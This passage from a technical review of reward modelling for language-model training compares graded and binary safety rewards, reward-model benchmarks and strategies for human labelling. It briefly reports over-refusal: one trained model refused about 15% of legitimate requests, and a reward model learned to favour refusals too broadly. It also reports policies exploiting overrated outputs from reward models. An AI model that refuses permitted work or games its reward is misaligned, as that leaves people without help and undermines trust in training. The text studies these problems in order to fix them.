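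The difference was larger between two released models. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers. The lower severity resembles Yao and colleagues' finding that training on ranked wrong answers made models "less wrong". But the two released models differ in many ways, and even the controlled comparison changed the example answers and the treatment of helpfulness along with the severity grading. The results support the method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of grading severity.

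### Graded and yes-or-no labels compared

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) changed only the form of the reward. They used Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. One reward was 1 minus this probability, and the other was 1 if the probability was below 50% and 0 otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with each reward, using GRPO, and tested it on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, where lower scores mean safer answers.

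| Reward | HarmBench, two runs | StrongREJECT, two runs | Groups with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 0.018 | – |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 0.009, 0.013 | 70–75% |
| Binary | 16.3%, 16.7% | 0.021, 0.022 | 92% |

Using Jev's probability as the reward worked much better than the binary reward in one run and slightly better in the other. Harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became more common with the binary reward, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points according to a second judge, but rarer in all 11 runs with the probability reward. One reason may be that nearly all groups of eight answers had identical scores under the binary reward, as the last column shows.

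A probability of harm does not measure severity, however, so an answer that is certain to be slightly harmful scores worse than one with a 60% chance of being catastrophic. Lee and colleagues did not test rewards with three or five levels. Their result supports graded rewards in general but does not show that a policy benefits from learning which harms are worse.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* grades answers from 1 to 5 by how fully they carry out a harmful request, so a requested slur and working malware can both get a 5. Yuan and colleagues' scale combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is, which is closer to what the two-policy example requires.

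Studies of the judges themselves reach different conclusions about what severity labels add. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) found that training safety classifiers on graded labels brought the largest improvement over binary training. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), severity data was the main source of improvement in ranking violations, but not in separating safe answers from unsafe ones.

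Even good severity labels have little effect if the training method gives them little weight. *Beyond Seeing* (2026), a study of models that describe images, changes the DPO loss to require a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers when the rejected one contains a more serious hallucination. With its reported settings, the most serious hallucinations increase the first update by only about 2.5%.

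### Whether a strict boundary makes grading unnecessary

A defender of binary rewards can reply that severity matters only for failures that the trained policy still produces. If training with a strict boundary between good and bad outputs removes all failures, the reward model doesn't need to rank them by severity.

For common failures, separating good outputs from bad is usually enough. If a policy gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight answers contain at least one. A binary reward makes such answers less likely whenever they appear in a group with a good one, and Shang and colleagues showed that the exact score of an output below the policy's average hardly matters.

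The reply is much weaker for rare failures. Lee and colleagues scored 76,800 answers in each training run. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear about 77 times in such a run, but one that occurs once in a million would have a 7% chance of appearing. A model that later wrote a billion answers would still produce the rarer failure about 1,000 times.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that training directly lowers a bad output's probability only if the policy writes that output. Otherwise the probability falls only through changes to other outputs. They also ran a small test with two-word outputs, where they could calculate the total probability of offensive outputs exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all.

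A harsher penalty has no direct effect on an output that never appears. Zhao and colleagues instead train a second model to find outputs that are both bad and fairly likely under the policy, then lower the probability of those outputs. This made offensive outputs much rarer in a small test without reducing the average reward. In limited tests, the second model learned better from graded scores than from a threshold. The researchers suspect that a threshold gives it no guidance until it finds an output bad enough to cross it. Severity scores can therefore help with rare failures by guiding the search for them.

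The reply also leaves out that removing every failure can make a model less useful. The model that Mu and colleagues trained on human ratings produced no disallowed content in the human evaluation, but it refused about 15% of legitimate requests. When a developer must accept some failures to keep a model useful, which ones are tolerable depends on how severe they are.

Suppose detailed answers to some type of question break a rule 5% of the time and otherwise earn a reward of 1, while a cautious summary always earns 0.5. If every violation earns 0, the detailed answers average 0.95, so the policy learns to write them whether the violation is a rude remark or instructions for a weapon. OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, has the same limit, because a violation can lose only the reward the answer would otherwise have earned. If weapon instructions earn −100, detailed answers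 that risk them average about −4, and the policy learns to write the summary. Applying the same penalty to rude remarks would make the policy write summaries even where the only risk is rudeness.

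## Which tests of a reward model predict the trained model's quality

Testing every candidate reward model in a full training run would cost too much, so developers usually choose one by its benchmark score. Benchmarks can also help test the three views. If misordering poor outputs does no harm, a test that ignores it should predict the trained model's quality better than ranking accuracy does. Shang and colleagues built such a test, and it usually predicted quality better than ranking accuracy did, but its predictions were still poor.

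### How closely results follow accuracy

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) made an early case against relying on reward model accuracy. The researchers used PPO to train T5 models, which are small, older language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. They used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness that varied in accuracy because they had been trained for different lengths of time. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models, and the researchers suggested that the most accurate ones led to overfitting.

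The judges in this experiment were also reward models, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% on the three tasks. The best reward models under test reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the judges were only about one percentage point more accurate. Later researchers have mostly kept only the narrower conclusion that accuracy alone is not enough. Razin and colleagues built on this and other results when they proposed reward variance as a missing factor. Chen and colleagues' data only partly fit that explanation. The reward models that produced the best trained models gave more variable rewards than the most accurate reward models did for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

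Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link more systematically. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model took a turn as the true standard of quality while the other nine served as imperfect reward models, which made 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers ran best-of-1,280 sampling and PPO without a KL penalty, and calculated

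(quality gained with the imperfect scores) / (quality gained with the true scores).

Accuracy on the first version of RewardBench had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The correlations are imprecise. When the researchers varied the KL penalty in PPO, the correlation was 0.67 with a moderate penalty and 0.48 with none, although PPO without a penalty had given 0.61 before.

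In the idealised case of independent, normally distributed quality and errors, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. If d is the share of a gain in score that is real, then

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d) / π.

An accuracy of 65% means about 21% of the gain is real, 75% means half, and 90% means about 90%. Wen and colleagues found reward models far from this curve. With one model as the true standard, quality hardly fell as selection became stronger, while with another, quality fell for nearly every reward model, even at similar accuracies. The kind of error must therefore matter as well as the number.

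### Which comparisons predict best

To find out which pairs are worth testing, Wen and colleagues ranked several answers to each prompt by true quality and drew the better and worse answers from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted PPO results when the pairs contained a high-ranked answer and a middle-ranked one, and best-of-N results when they contained a middle-ranked answer and a low-ranked one. Which model wrote the answers mattered less. With answers from the policy itself, the correlation between accuracy and results was 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO. With answers from three other models, it was 0.68 to 0.70 for best-of-N and 0.53 to 0.60 for PPO.

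The PPO result supports the view that a reward model must rank the best outputs accurately. The best-of-N result is harder to explain, because best-of-1,280 nearly always selects an output from the top 1% of scores. Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-N optimises less strongly than PPO. Alternatively, flipping labels may make a reward model worse across the whole scale, so that the most predictive pairs are those that measure the overall damage most precisely. A test could then predict results well without containing the errors that cause them. The most predictive pairs did not consist of two low-ranked answers for either PPO or best-of-N.

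Some benchmarks ignore the order among poor answers. Most items in *RewardBench 2* have one right answer and three wrong ones. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar test on requests from real users, with GPT-4's ratings as the standard. Each item has a winner and a list of at least two losers, and the reward model passes if it scores the winner above all the losers, regardless of how it orders them.

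The list test can separate reward models that score alike on pairs. On *RMB*'s questions about harmful requests, ArmoRM (a small open reward model) and Gemini 1.5 Pro both chose correctly in 66% of pairs, but ArmoRM passed 50% of the lists and Gemini 30%. Zhou and colleagues report that the list test tracked the results of best-of-N sampling on other benchmarks more closely than their pairwise test did. We would expect this if overrating poor outputs does more harm than misordering them. But the list test is also harder and more like best-of-N sampling, and either difference could explain its advantage.

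*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark, PPE, that includes a purer test of the boundary view. The test uses 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check which answers are correct. One measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the reward model scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so the order within either group doesn't affect it. Another part of PPE measures accuracy on 16,038 pairs of chatbot answers that visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, had voted on.

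The researchers checked these measures against human opinion of trained models. Each of nine reward models scored 16 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one in a preference pair, and an answer picked at random from the ranking became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting models and some that had not had this training. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error.

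Among the measures based on correct and wrong answers, the area under the curve correlated most strongly with the votes, ahead of the quality of the best-of-32 choice, which depends only on the top-ranked answer. Plain accuracy on the human votes did better still, with a correlation of 0.77. The answer pairs in that test came from 20 leading chatbots, so many presumably contained two acceptable answers, and testing fine distinctions between good answers may have helped. A simpler explanation is that the test and the final evaluation used the same website and the same kind of voters.

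With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on many types of prompt, so the best one probably did well partly by luck. They also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average performance did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training.

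### Forgiving errors below the policy's average

Shang and colleagues derived their test from their analysis of policy gradient methods, in which outputs scoring below the policy's average seldom gain probability. For each prompt they estimate that average, V̄, by sampling from the policy. Let y⁺ be the better output in a test item and y₁⁻, y₂⁻ and so on the worse ones. Plain accuracy requires y⁺ to outscore all the others. Harm-aware accuracy requires only that

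max r(y_k⁻) < max{r(y⁺), V̄}.

The reward model thus passes if it ranks the outputs correctly, or if all the worse outputs score below the policy's average. Suppose again that a policy writes six answers of quality 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 equally often. Each answer's score equals its quality, except that for the errors listed in the table, the overrated answer scores 10 and the underrated one scores 0.

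| Reward | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Quality of the best-of-6 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three poor answers in reverse order | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 9 |
| Three good answers in reverse order | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 7 |
| One poor answer above all the others | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 3 |
| One good answer below all the others | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 9 |
| Binary | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 8 on average |

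The two reward models that return the best answer get perfect scores on harm-aware accuracy. But the model that overrates a poor answer scores the same as the one that reverses the good answers, although overrating leads to an unacceptable choice. The test also adapts to the policy. If the policy writes only the three poor answers, the average score in the first row falls to 2, and the test then penalizes all three errors.

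One weakness of the test is that the reward model's own scores, rather than true quality, determine which errors count. If the test answers come from a much weaker model than the policy, nearly all of them may score below the policy's average. Even a reward model that ranked them at random would then pass.

Shang and colleagues compared how well harm-aware accuracy and plain accuracy predict the improvement in true quality from training, using ArmoRM to measure true quality. They trained each of four language models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, with each of 13 reward models, three times per pair, using a policy gradient method called RLOO. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the improvement than plain accuracy did, and picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually gave up less of the available improvement than picking by plain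 accuracy. The results were similar with another set of prompts, another reward model as the standard of quality, and a GPT model as judge.

However, all the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the result favours ignoring errors below the average only because the improvement recurred in several settings. The researchers also tried giving less weight to outputs that the policy rarely writes, since errors on those should do little harm in a short run, but this did not help consistently. The source of the test items mattered more. Items from *RewardBench 2* predicted the results much worse than items from the data set that supplied the training prompts.

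### Selection is easier to predict than training

*RewardBench 2* predicts best-of-N results much better. When 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from Tülu-3-8B-SFT on seven standard tests, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results. Higher scores on *RM-Bench* (2024) also correlate with better best-of-N results in coding and mathematics.

The results were different for training. *RewardBench 2* used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before this training, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table, a matched reward model is one built from the Tülu family and trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO.

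| Reward models | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched models | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor matched models | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6, 66.7 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |

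Very low accuracy did harm training, contrary to a strong reading of the accuracy paradox. But among the nine matched models, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores had no visible effect on results after PPO, and the correlation was slightly negative (about −0.26). The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at selection, yet they barely improved the policy in training. The developers therefore advise using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to retrain a reward model for one's own policy, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

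The PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each run across several settings. A careful developer would choose a model this way, but it hides any later decline, so reward models that differ in how soon they cause over-optimisation could look the same.

Wen and colleagues found a similar difference between selection and training when they split their results by subject. Reward model accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with mathematics results at 0.61 for best-of-N but only 0.15 for PPO. A reward model's errors on one prompt cannot affect the answer to another in best-of-N, whereas every prompt changes the same policy in training.

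### How far the tests separate the three views

Reward models that are accurate in one respect tend to be accurate in others, so very different tests can give nearly the same ranking. Across the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment, scores on *RewardBench 2*, *RM-Bench*, the first RewardBench and both parts of PPE correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98. The deliberately bad reward models account for some of this agreement. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) reports that even calibration, which is how well a reward model's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, correlates strongly with benchmark accuracy. To separate the three views, researchers would need reward models that differ in only one part of the scale.

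The choice of reward models also affects how predictive a test appears. Almost any test looks predictive if the comparison includes a few very bad models, and a useful test can look worthless if all the models are strong. Frick and colleagues chose their nine reward models partly for high scores on the first RewardBench, and among those nine the scores correlated negatively with the votes.

Another problem is using a model to stand in for true quality. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, this model and the imperfect reward models shared a base model and most of their training labels. They could therefore share a bias, such as a bias toward long answers, that human judges would count as an error. Frick and colleagues avoided this by using human votes, but the expense limited them to one starting model and one training method.

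Tests with short lists of answers also reveal little about bad outputs that are rare but overrated. The reward model in the earlier example gives the worst 1% of a policy's outputs the highest scores, which ruins best-of-256 sampling. If the three wrong answers in each test item were a random sample of the policy's outputs, this reward model would fail only about 3% of the items. Checking the highest scores among many outputs, as *Whether or Where?* does, is better suited to finding such errors.

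The experiments provide the least evidence on whether the order among poor outputs carries useful information, because they leave out most of the cases where it should matter. PPE's checkable part excludes almost all prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% of the time. The policy in the *RewardBench 2* experiments and the one Wen and colleagues used could already write good answers to many prompts. A test that ignores the order among failures loses little with such policies, but it could be a poor way to choose a reward model for a policy that almost always fails.

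## Where human labelling effort should go

The simplest way to spend a labelling budget is to draw pairs of a policy's outputs at random and ask people which is better. The share of each kind of comparison then depends on how often the policy writes good outputs. If 5% are good, 1,000 random comparisons include about 900 between two poor outputs, 95 between a good output and a poor one, and only 2 or 3 between two good ones. The table gives the same breakdown for better policies.

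| Share of good outputs | Two poor outputs | One good, one poor | Two good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 902 | 95 | 2 or 3 |
| 20% | 640 | 320 | 40 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 80% | 40 | 320 | 640 |

When the policy is weak, nine in ten labels rank poor outputs against each other, but most labels rank good outputs against each other once the policy is strong, even though the developer hasn't changed the sampling.

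### Rating first and comparing second

A developer with a weak policy can get to the good outputs sooner by splitting the labelling into two stages. Labellers first rate 400 outputs as good or bad, which finds about 20 good ones. They then compare the good outputs with each other, which gives up to 190 pairs. Random sampling would need about 76,000 comparisons to produce as many pairs of good outputs. The ratings also give 20 × 380 = 7,600 pairs in which a good output is preferred to a poor one, with no further labelling. If a comparison takes twice as long as a rating, both stages together take as much time as 390 comparisons. They can take less when the labels are reliable, because 20 outputs can then be sorted with at most 69 comparisons.

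The figure of 190 assumes that all 400 outputs answer the same prompt. If they answer 40 prompts, ten each, labellers still find about 20 good outputs, but on average only four or five pairs of them share a prompt. To get more pairs to compare, the developer can have many outputs rated for each of a few prompts, though this covers fewer subjects, or ask labellers to compare answers to different prompts. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) found in *Reviving The Classics* that adding comparisons across prompts made labelling significantly more efficient.

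Hurried ratings also cause trouble when good outputs are rare. Suppose 20 of 400 outputs are good, and labellers pass 5% of the poor outputs and miss 10% of the good ones. They would then mark 18 good outputs and 19 poor ones as "good", and only 153 of the 666 possible pairs among these would contain two good outputs. Rating those 37 outputs again would remove most of the errors if the errors were random.

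The plan fails if the policy almost never succeeds. At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer who rates 400 outputs will find no good ones about two times out of three. The developer then has to compare poor outputs, find an easier set of prompts or get good outputs from somewhere else.

### How far apart the two outputs should be

Labellers often disagree, whichever outputs they compare. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, cite agreement rates of only 60% to 70% between crowdworkers. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. On about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

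The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the sorted data. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on new pairs, and those trained on the next two did no better than chance. The other six tenths were useful, although training on the top tenth led to overfitting. Many labels at the bottom were probably mistakes. GPT-4's choices matched only 16% of the labels in the lowest group checked, compared with 54% where the gap was near zero and 96% in the highest group. Rechecking a suspicious pair may therefore help more than labelling a new one, because correcting a wrong label can turn a harmful example into a useful one.

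Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested whether developers should drop pairs of answers with similar scores. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used its scores to select the pairs with the widest gaps. They then trained a second reward model on those pairs and used it for PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to the chosen answers in the data set.

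| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share of pairs kept for widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Less data gave better results on all three models. The researchers report the best subset size for each method, which inflates the results for both kinds of subset, but the gains over the random subsets are several times the sampling error of about 2 points. Performance generally fell when they kept less than half of the data, and they suspect that the reward model then learned too simple a preference.

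One reason to avoid close pairs is that they take many labels to settle. If two outputs differ by 0.2 in true score, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that labellers prefer the better one 55% of the time. The developer would need about 270 labels on that pair for the majority to be right with 95% probability. With a difference of 2, three labels are enough.

Neither experiment saved any labelling, because people had already compared every pair before the researchers discarded some. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose the pairs before any were labelled. For each prompt they collected answers from 30 language models, and a group of small neural networks predicted a range of plausible scores for each answer. A selection rule then picked two answers, and a large language model labelled them in place of a person.

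The rules can choose different pairs. Suppose the plausible scores run from 1.5 to 2.5 for answer A, from −1 to 3 for B and from −1.5 to −0.5 for C. The DeltaUCB rule picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which is B and C because they could differ by 4.5 points. InfoMax picks the pair whose order is most uncertain, which is A and B. MaxMinLCB, which is meant to identify the best answer, also picks A and B.

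The researchers used each rule's data to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows gains in points over the untrained starting model, and the DPO result is an average over four tests. Differences below 0.8 points for DPO or 2 points for reward models could be noise.

| How the rule chooses two answers | Gain from DPO | Reward model's gain on *RewardBench 2* |
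|---|---|---|
| Widest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One probably high, one probably low (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large Qwen model over a small one, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain order (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two probably strong answers (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best answer and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 1.6 | 23.0 |

Among the rules that use labels, choosing pairs with wide gaps worked best on both measures. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs did better than 60,000 random ones. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full data set without active selection. Using model size in place of labels worked very well for DPO but produced a poor reward model, probably because all the answers came from the same two models.

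The reward models in the last two rows did worse than the one trained on random pairs, which is evidence against collecting only comparisons between strong answers. However, *RewardBench 2* mostly tests whether a reward model scores a right answer above wrong ones, so it would miss an improvement in ranking good answers. Zhang and colleagues got better policies from pairs of great answers, though they used those pairs to refine rubrics.

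### The case for close pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for the opposite policy. They want a reward model that orders every pair correctly with as few labels as possible. If the gap between two answers is estimated to lie between 1 and 5, their order is already clear, and more labels would only make the estimate more precise. If it is estimated to lie between −0.2 and 0.8, the order is still in doubt, so they would label that pair next. Their methods achieved higher reward model accuracy and better best-of-N sampling results than earlier ways of choosing pairs.

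This conclusion follows from Zhao and Jun's stated aim of getting a reward model to rank the second- and third-best answers correctly too. A developer who only needs the model to score poor outputs below good ones can leave the order of many close pairs undecided, particularly when both outputs are poor.

A simple calculation suggests a compromise. Suppose a reward model has one unknown weight, and two outputs differ in score by d. A label on this pair then provides information about the weight in proportion to

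d² × p × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that a labeller prefers the better output. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for near-ties, because their labels are hardest to predict. The factor d² is largest for outputs that differ a lot, because near-identical outputs reveal little about what matters. The product is 0.01 at a gap of 0.2, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.17 at a gap of 5. It peaks at 0.44 when the gap is about 2.4 and 92% of labellers would agree. Shen and colleagues use the same measure of information, in a much more general form, and likewise recommend pairs with moderate differences.

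The policy's current behaviour matters as well. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) notes that some researchers select pairs with a large gap according to a reward model, while others select pairs with a small gap in DPO's implicit score. The two rules can conflict on the same pair. The paper proposes selecting pairs where the reward model's gap most exceeds the implicit one. In these pairs, the answers differ clearly but the policy has yet to learn the difference.

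Close pairs, in which the two answers have similar ratings, may still be useful to developers who already have them. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap in rating and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. DPO worked best on the widest gaps and worst on the narrowest. But when they used DPO on the wide-gap pairs and then trained the policy to imitate the chosen answers from the close pairs, the policy did better than with DPO alone. Since imitation doesn't use the rejected answers, this result is a reason to keep good answers but only a weak reason to pay for close comparisons.

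### Ties and degrees of preference

Labellers can say when they cannot tell two outputs apart, but many training pipelines discard those pairs. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that labellers for Llama 3 marked each preference as significant, ordinary, slight or marginal, but Llama 3's developers trained on only the two stronger levels.

Liu and colleagues kept ties and slight preferences by changing the target in the Bradley–Terry loss. The target is 1 for a clear preference, 0.5 for a tie, and between 0.5 and 1 for a slight preference. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. They then trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs, varying the share of ties and using a much larger reward model's scores to generate the labels.

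| Share of ties | Llama 1B, similar data | Llama 1B, *RewardBench* | Gemma 2B, similar data | Gemma 2B, *RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

A moderate share of ties helped slightly on data like the training set but gave no consistent gain on RewardBench. Each tie replaced a clear preference, so the table shows that ties, up to a moderate share, are about as useful as other labels, and a developer who discards them loses useful data.

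Recording how strongly labellers prefer one output seems a better use of their effort. Labels with five levels instead of two raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for the Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the Gemma model. The labeller has already read both outputs, so the extra question takes little additional effort. But real labellers may be less consistent than the simulated ones. Liu and colleagues suggest defining "slightly better" for them as an answer that 75% of people would prefer.

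Ties between poor outputs could also help with GRPO, which scales up even tiny score differences when every output in a group is bad. A reward model that has learned to score equally bad outputs equally would give GRPO less noise to amplify, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Active learning uses a model's current state to choose which examples people label next, usually those where its predictions are least certain. Results for preference labels are mixed.

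The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched what a conventional method achieved with 200,000. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks each predicted, for every pair, which answer a labeller would prefer. The method then selected for labelling the pair on which the predictions varied most. When the task was to name the sentiment of a sentence, for example, it selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

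Only part of this saving comes from choosing uncertain pairs. The conventional method collected every comparison from the starting model's answers, while the new one updated the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64. A version that made these updates but chose pairs at random also did much better than the conventional method. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human labels. The thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

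Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from actively selecting which pairs to label. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh outputs, and a judge labelled either random pairs or actively selected ones. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. It did prevent some collapses. With one judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of about 10 points when it trained for harmlessness on random pairs, with huge variation between runs, but did not fall with active selection.

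The two studies define active selection differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit score. The policy already separates those pairs, so labelling them may not improve it much. InfoMax, which is closer to the DeepMind rule, did about as well as random choice for reward models in the table above and worse than random choice for DPO.

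Real labellers make it harder to choose which pairs to label, because a reward model can be uncertain about a pair for two reasons. It may have been trained on too few similar examples, in which case another label helps, or people may disagree about the pair, in which case one more label won't resolve the uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that active selection often helped on simulated control tasks with perfect labels. With crowdsourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection.

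Active selection is more promising when labels are very scarce and the developer knows what is missing. In the robotics paper *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) identified which aspects of a task a person's earlier teaching had covered poorly, and chose comparisons that targeted those aspects. In simulation, this beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few comparisons. In a user study, telling people which aspect each question was about also helped, and each technique made the other more effective.

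Developers can also use uncertainty to decide who labels each pair. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that uses a low-compute reward model to score most pairs and sends only those the model is uncertain about to a stronger judge. A developer could likewise reserve human experts for the uncertain pairs.

### Looking for overrated outputs

A reward model can overrate some poor outputs with little uncertainty, and choosing pairs by uncertainty would miss them. Developers can easily look for these outputs by sorting all the outputs by score and having people read the ones at the top.

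Checking only the highest-scoring answers takes far fewer labels than ranking the poor ones. Suppose a policy writes 64 answers to each of 300 prompts, and labellers judge only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. If all 300 are acceptable, the developer can be 95% confident that best-of-64 picks a poor answer less than 1% of the time. Reaching the same assurance by rating random outputs would take about 19,000 ratings, because fewer than 1 output in 6,400 can be overrated if best-of-64 is to stay under that 1% limit. If 5% of outputs are good, sorting the 61 or so poor answers to one prompt would take at least 279 comparisons, nearly as many labels as checking the highest-scoring answers to all 300.

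Ranking the poor answers might not even expose the problem. If labellers compare an overrated answer with a worse one, they confirm the order that the reward model already has. They need to judge the answer against the boundary or against a good answer. Once they have found an overrated answer, the developer can pair it with a good answer to the same prompt and add the pair to the training data. (With 5% good outputs, about 4% of prompts would have no good answer among the 64, and a poor winner there is not evidence of overrating.)

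OpenAI used this idea in 2023 to train a reward model that checks mathematical solutions step by step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers "convincing wrong answers", solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong result. They estimated that selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful, based on experiments in which a large reward model replaced the human labellers. Finding these solutions took little human effort because a program could check the final results. For essays or medical advice, people have to read the top-scoring outputs to find the poor ones.

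Correcting a small number of labels can greatly change a reward model. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 examples of users' reactions in real conversations with chatbots. Users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request, so the reward model learned to give refusals low scores. A language model found and corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the data. On a test where the right answer is to refuse, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4%.

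The same corrections lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on ordinary requests, where the right answer is to help. The reward model had apparently learned to favour refusals too broadly. A developer who corrects one kind of error should therefore also collect labels on similar-looking cases where the opposite judgement is correct.

### Fresh labels during training

Corrections like these cover only what the policy writes now. As training continues, the policy moves towards other high-scoring outputs, including some that no labeller has seen. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) addressed this by updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. Asghari and colleagues note that more frequent updates bring larger improvements, but that retraining everything from scratch each time becomes expensive.

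Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how many expert labels such a routine needs on tasks without checkable answers. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, critiquing each output and scoring it out of 100. The reward model was a copy of the weaker model that was meant to grade as the expert would.

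Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 grades and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. Ye and Benton measured the gains from each method that used fewer expert grades as a percentage of these gains.

| Reward model | Expert grades for fine-tuning | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions only | none | 8% | 39% |
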